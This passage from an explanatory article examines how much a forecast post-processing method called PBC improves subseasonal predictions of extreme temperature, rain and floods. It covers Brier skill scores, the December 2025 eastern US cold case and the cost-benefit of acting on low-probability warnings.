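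These ties give little reason to doubt the rankings. ECMWF scores the submitted forecasts itself, but it publishes its evaluation scripts and, after each period, the forecasts, so outsiders can recalculate the results. Schloer also had a competing entry that MicroDuet beat. The ties matter more for matters of judgment, such as which comparisons to publish and how to describe them, and ECMWF's analysis is not an independent review of PBC on those points.

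Winning also does not mean that ECMWF will adopt the method. In January 2026, ECMWF staff told the board that operational use of competition entries was unlikely for now, except for work related to ECMWF's own AI model. Their efforts to extend that model to the subseasonal range did not include post-processing, the approach that had won the first two periods.

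## Extreme weather and floods

Entrants in the AI Weather Quest forecast only the chance that conditions will fall in each fifth of the range of values for the time of year. A week in the warmest fifth is not very extreme, since any one place has about ten of them a year. Guan and colleagues therefore also tested PBC on the top and bottom 5% of values, each of which occurs in two or three weeks a year at any one place. "Extreme" here means unusual for the time of year, so an extreme high in January may be a mild week.

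### Retraining on twentieths

PBC works with any number of ranges. For this test, the researchers retrained it on 20 ranges instead of five, which gives each cell and week 19 thresholds instead of four. The repair step, the averaging and the two corrections work as before. The chance of an extreme low is the cumulative probability at the lowest threshold, and the chance of an extreme high is 1 minus the cumulative probability at the highest.

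The method has fewer examples of rare events to learn from. Persistence++ fits its weights to about 1,000 separate weeks, but only about 50 of those are in the top 5%. The recent weeks also add little at the outer thresholds, because only about one week in 20 crosses them. Debias++ chooses its window by the RPS over all thresholds, and the two outer ones account for just 3% of climatology's RPS, so the choice depends mostly on ordinary weather.

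The 5% thresholds are also uncertain because they come from such a short record. The true chance of exceeding the top threshold is typically three or four percentage points away from 5%, so the "5%" event might happen in 2% of weeks in one cell and 9% in another.

### The Brier skill score

For a single yes-or-no event, the researchers use the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

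BS = (F − O)²

F is the forecast chance of the event, and O is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The RPS is a sum of Brier scores, one for each threshold. The Brier skill score compares the forecast with climatology in the same way as the RPSS:

BSS = 1 − total BS of the forecast / total BS of climatology

For an event in the top 5%, climatology always gives a chance of 5%. Suppose a forecaster instead gives 23% in one week out of ten and 3% in the rest, and that these odds are exactly right. Over 1,000 weeks, the penalties are:

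| Forecast chance | Weeks | Extreme weeks among them | Forecast's penalty | Climatology's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100 | 23 | 17.71 | 20.95 |
| 3% | 900 | 27 | 26.19 | 26.55 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 43.90 | 47.50 |

The BSS is 1 − 43.90/47.50, or about 0.08. That is a good score for forecasts this far ahead, but 77 of the 100 forecasts with a raised chance are not followed by an extreme week, and more than half of the extreme weeks occur when the forecast chance was 3%.

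A calibrated forecast must average 5% over time, so high probabilities have to be rare. A forecaster could give 80% in at most one week in 16, and would then have to give 0% in all the others. If those probabilities were right, the BSS would be about 0.79, roughly ten times the score in the example. The signals available three weeks ahead are weak, so a calibrated forecast will nearly always give extreme weather a probability below 50%, even in weeks when the risk is several times higher than normal.

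### Results for 2016–2024

In week 3, PBC raised the BSS of ECMWF's debiased forecasts by 51% for extremely high temperatures, from 0.07 to about 0.11, and by 39% for extremely high pressure, from 0.05 to about 0.07. In a forecast like the example, the temperature gain would raise the chance given in the flagged weeks from about 22% to 26%.

The April preprint defined extremes more loosely, as the outer fifths. It gives ranges that cover both extreme highs and extreme lows, and its results point the same way:

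| | Gain over debiasing, week 3 (fifths) | Gain over debiasing, week 4 (fifths) | Cells improved, week 4 (fifths) | Cells improved, week 4 (twentieths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 31–35% | 44–54% | 87–92% | 85% |
| Pressure | 15–41% | 35–95% | 87–94% | 90% |
| Rain | Over 100% | Over 100% | 96–97% | 96% |

The percentage improvements for rain mean little because the debiased forecasts have so little skill to begin with. The larger percentages for week 4 are probably also partly due to lower starting scores.

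A count of improved cells is noisier for twentieths. The 939 test dates cover about 470 separate weeks, so a typical cell had only 23 or 24 weeks in its top 5%. More cells will therefore look better or worse by chance, so it is somewhat reassuring that the shares of improved cells hardly fell.

Warming contributes to the temperature score because it makes extreme highs more common than the thresholds imply. In a tropical climate where weekly temperatures typically vary by 1 °C, a shift of 0.3 °C raises the chance of a "top 5%" week to about 9%. The effect is much weaker where the weather varies more. Knowing about the warming would add only about 0.01 to the score for the mix of three climates used earlier for the RPSS.

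Errors in the thresholds may matter more. A forecaster who knew only how often each cell crosses its threshold would have a BSS of about 0.03, nearly as much as PBC's gain for temperature. PBC can partly learn these frequencies from past outcomes, while operational debiasing can't. Such a correction makes the probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't help a user identify which weeks are riskier.

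Thresholds of zero in dry places again distort the score for extremely low rainfall. If a quarter of the scored cells had such a threshold, a forecast could gain about 0.02 by giving them a 0% chance of rainfall below zero, which would not help predict a drought.

### What the flood test measures

To see whether the gains extend to disasters, Guan and colleagues took floods from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, an alert service run by the United Nations and the European Commission. For each flood, they calculated the BSS for extreme rain in the grid cells within a 20-by-20-degree box around its center.

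PBC raised the skill of ECMWF's raw forecasts by 76–92% for about 2,430 floods, and by 86–150% for the 88 severe ones. Operational debiasing mostly lowered the raw forecasts' skill, as it does for rain in general. The April preprint covered only 543 floods, from 2022–2024, and scored forecasts of the wettest fifth instead of the wettest 5%. There, the raw and debiased forecasts often did worse than climatology, while PBC's skill was positive in each of the three years.

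These results are for regional rain. Near the equator, the box is about 2,200 kilometers on a side and holds roughly 180 cells. A flood may affect one or two of them. For a flood near Valencia, Spain, the box would stretch from Paris to the Sahara, so a forecast could score well for getting the rain right in France even if it was wrong about Valencia.

Even a perfect rain forecast for the right cell would not be enough to predict a flood, because flooding also depends on how wet the soil already is, melting snow, dams and rain that fell upstream. A cloudburst can flood a town in an hour without making the week's total rainfall extreme across a cell 150 kilometers wide. In the April version, the scored week began on the day the flood began, so some of the rain that caused it may have fallen before then.

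The test also leaves out weeks without floods, which favors forecasts that overstate the chance of extreme rain. Suppose that in flood weeks, extreme rain covers 10% of the cells in the box instead of the usual 5%. A forecast that gave every cell a 10% chance every week of the year would have a BSS of 0.03 in the flood test, but −0.05 over all weeks. PBC's rain forecasts also improved in the global test, which includes every kind of week, so overstating the chance of extreme rain is unlikely to explain the result. But the flood scores don't measure how often PBC raised that chance and no flood came.

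The 88 severe floods are enough to detect only a large gain. If the improvement in BSS typically varies by 0.1 from one flood to the next, an average over 88 independent floods will be off by about 0.01, compared with 0.002 for 2,430 floods. Raw ECMWF rain forecasts have very little skill. If their BSS around the severe floods was about 0.02, doubling it would add 0.02, about twice the typical error. Floods also come in clusters, and two in the same monsoon week may have nearly the same box, so the effective number is smaller than 88, too small to tell whether PBC helps more with river floods than with storms, or more in Asia than in Africa.

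### The cold of December 2025 in the eastern United States

The best-known single case is a forecast by MicroDuet, the competition entry that combines PBC with the neural network PoET. On November 20, 2025, the team submitted its week 4 forecast, for December 15–21. According to Guan and colleagues, the forecast predicted that month's cold-air outbreak in the eastern United States, which ECMWF's debiased model missed.

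Judah Cohen shared the forecast in a post on X in November, well before the event. He said the team's model put the world's broadest area of probable extreme cold over North America in the third week of December, from the Canadian plains to the US Atlantic coast, according to The Independent's *Parts of the US could see 'extreme' cold* (2025). SAN's *Winter is coming* reported that he also called the early December cold "the appetizer", with the main cold spell to follow in the middle of the month.

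The cold outbreak was severe, but most of it came before the target week. JAMSTEC's *Cold spell occuring from December 12 2025 to December 16 2025*, an entry in a Japanese research agency's catalog of extremes, describes a five-day cold spell centered on Wisconsin, with temperatures averaging 11 °C below normal. Much of the northern Midwest was already at least 5.5 °C below normal over the week of December 8–14, the target of the week 3 forecast issued on the same day, according to the Midwestern Regional Climate Center's *December 8-14, 2025*. The center's *December 2025 Overview* reports that the region was 4 to 9 °C below normal from December 1 to 15 and that most of it was 2 to 8 °C above normal from December 16 to 31, a change that came almost exactly at the start of the week 4 target.

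USDA's *Weekly Weather and Crop Bulletin* (2025) covers December 14–20, one day off the target week. Indianapolis set a record low for the date on the 14th, at −20 °C, and parts of West Virginia set records on the 15th. Record warmth then spread eastward. Over the week, Indianapolis, Chicago and Washington averaged 3.3 °C below normal, Boston about 1 °C below and Atlanta about half a degree below. Alaska had the largest departures in the country, with parts of the state more than 11 °C below normal.

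For a place where weekly averages typically vary by 3 °C, the coldest fifth begins about 2.5 °C below normal and the coldest 5% about 4.9 °C below. By these thresholds, the week of December 14–20 was in the coldest fifth in Indianapolis and Washington, but not in the coldest 5%. The target week, December 15–21, was probably milder because it excluded the 14th and included the 21st. If the 14th was 14 °C below normal in Indianapolis and the 21st was normal, the target week was about 1.3 °C below normal there.

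Farther west, the cold had already left most of the High Plains. Temperatures there were above normal from December 15 to 21, and parts of Wyoming and Colorado were 11 to 14 °C warmer than normal, Nippert reports in *Weekly Update* for the regional climate center. Only eastern North Dakota stayed clearly cold.

MicroDuet therefore seems to have predicted the right direction in much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, unlike ECMWF's debiased model. But it forecast a weekly average, and the records that made the outbreak memorable were for single days, several of them outside that week. The competition's forecasts also divide temperatures only into fifths, so the map could show where a week in the coldest fifth was likely but not how severe the cold would be.

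MIT News' *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* links the forecast to Cohen's research on the Arctic and says that the winning model combined machine learning with indicators such as October snow cover in Siberia. PBC has no such input. PoET uses all the variables in the archive of ECMWF's subseasonal forecasts, but it doesn't take October snow cover as a separate predictor either. Even a perfect forecast for December would therefore be weak evidence that Siberian snow helped.

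### The cold spells of January 2026

ECMWF's winter review examined three cold weeks: January 5–11 in Europe, January 12–18 across Eurasia and January 19–25 in North America. For each, the organizers calculated the temperature RPSS within the affected region and showed the ten best models. They singled out ECMWF's AIFShera for its results in all three weeks. AIFShera also scored well across the northern middle and high latitudes, which is better evidence of skill than three selected weeks.

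At the same webinar, the MicroEnsemble team also presented the North American snowstorm of January 19–25 as a case study. Its slides compared MicroDuet's forecast probabilities of a week in the wettest fifth with those from AIFSgaia, another version of ECMWF's AI model, and with the observed precipitation. The same week in North America was thus used to illustrate one model's strength in forecasting temperature and another's in forecasting precipitation.

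Striking successes are easy to find after the fact. Suppose a team checks 20 regions in each of 26 weeks, for a total of 520 cases. About 26 of them will be in the coldest 5%. If the team had flagged one case in ten at random, it would still have a 94% chance of flagging at least one of those 26, assuming the cases are independent.

A correct forecast is stronger evidence of skill if the team publicly predicted the event beforehand, as Cohen did. But if a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and climatology gives it 5%, the event is only four times as likely under the forecast as under climatology, so one success is modest evidence of skill. It is even weaker evidence if the forecaster made many other predictions that nobody remembers.

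Case studies can show whether a model predicted cold in the right region or just a neighboring one, and a bad miss may lead its developers to a fault. But measuring skill requires counting the failures as well as the successes. ECMWF has released all the winter forecasts, so a researcher could collect every case in which MicroDuet gave at least a 35% chance of temperatures in the coldest fifth, and check how often they occurred.

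### Acting on a one-in-four chance

Cohen told MIT News that three or four weeks' warning of an extreme event would give utilities, transportation systems and public agencies more time to prepare. Whether they should act on a warning depends on what preparing costs. If protecting a site for a week costs $10,000 and prevents $100,000 of damage in an extreme week, protection pays whenever the chance of such a week is above 10%.

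With the forecast from the Brier score example, which gives 23% in one week out of ten and 3% otherwise, the costs over 1,000 weeks would be:

| Policy | Protection | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | $0 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Always protect | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million |
| Protect when the chance is 23% | $1.0 million | $2.7 million | $3.7 million |

The forecast saves $1.3 million, even though most alarms are false and most extreme weeks occur without an alarm. If protection cost more than $23,000 a week, the forecast would be worthless because it would never justify protecting the site. Below $3,000, protecting the site every week would be cheaper than following the forecast.

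PBC's improvement for extreme heat, from 0.07 to about 0.11, would raise the saving in this example from about $1.2 million to $1.6 million. That increase of a third is worthwhile for such an inexpensive correction. But the saving accumulates over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. A manager would face about 74 false alarms in that time, and a few bad years could easily hide the benefit.

Guan and colleagues write that better forecasts of extremes could prevent deaths and save billions of dollars. That is possible, but they tested the forecasts rather than decisions based on them, and the example assumes that the odds are right for that site. Before relying on PBC, a user would want to know how often events it gave a 20% chance had occurred in that region and season. A global average can't establish this, and local evidence will be limited because each cell has only a couple of dozen separate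 extreme weeks in nine years.

Users also have to relate the forecast to the damage they might suffer. The forecast is for a weekly average in the top 5% for a large grid cell, whereas a water manager may care about ten days of rain in one river basin, or a hospital about three hot nights in a row. A power company would also need to know how likely several neighboring regions are to turn cold at once, which PBC doesn't provide. For most users, the sensible first steps are cheap and reversible, such as checking fuel stocks or moving maintenance to another week. More expensive measures can wait for the ordinary forecasts one or two weeks later.
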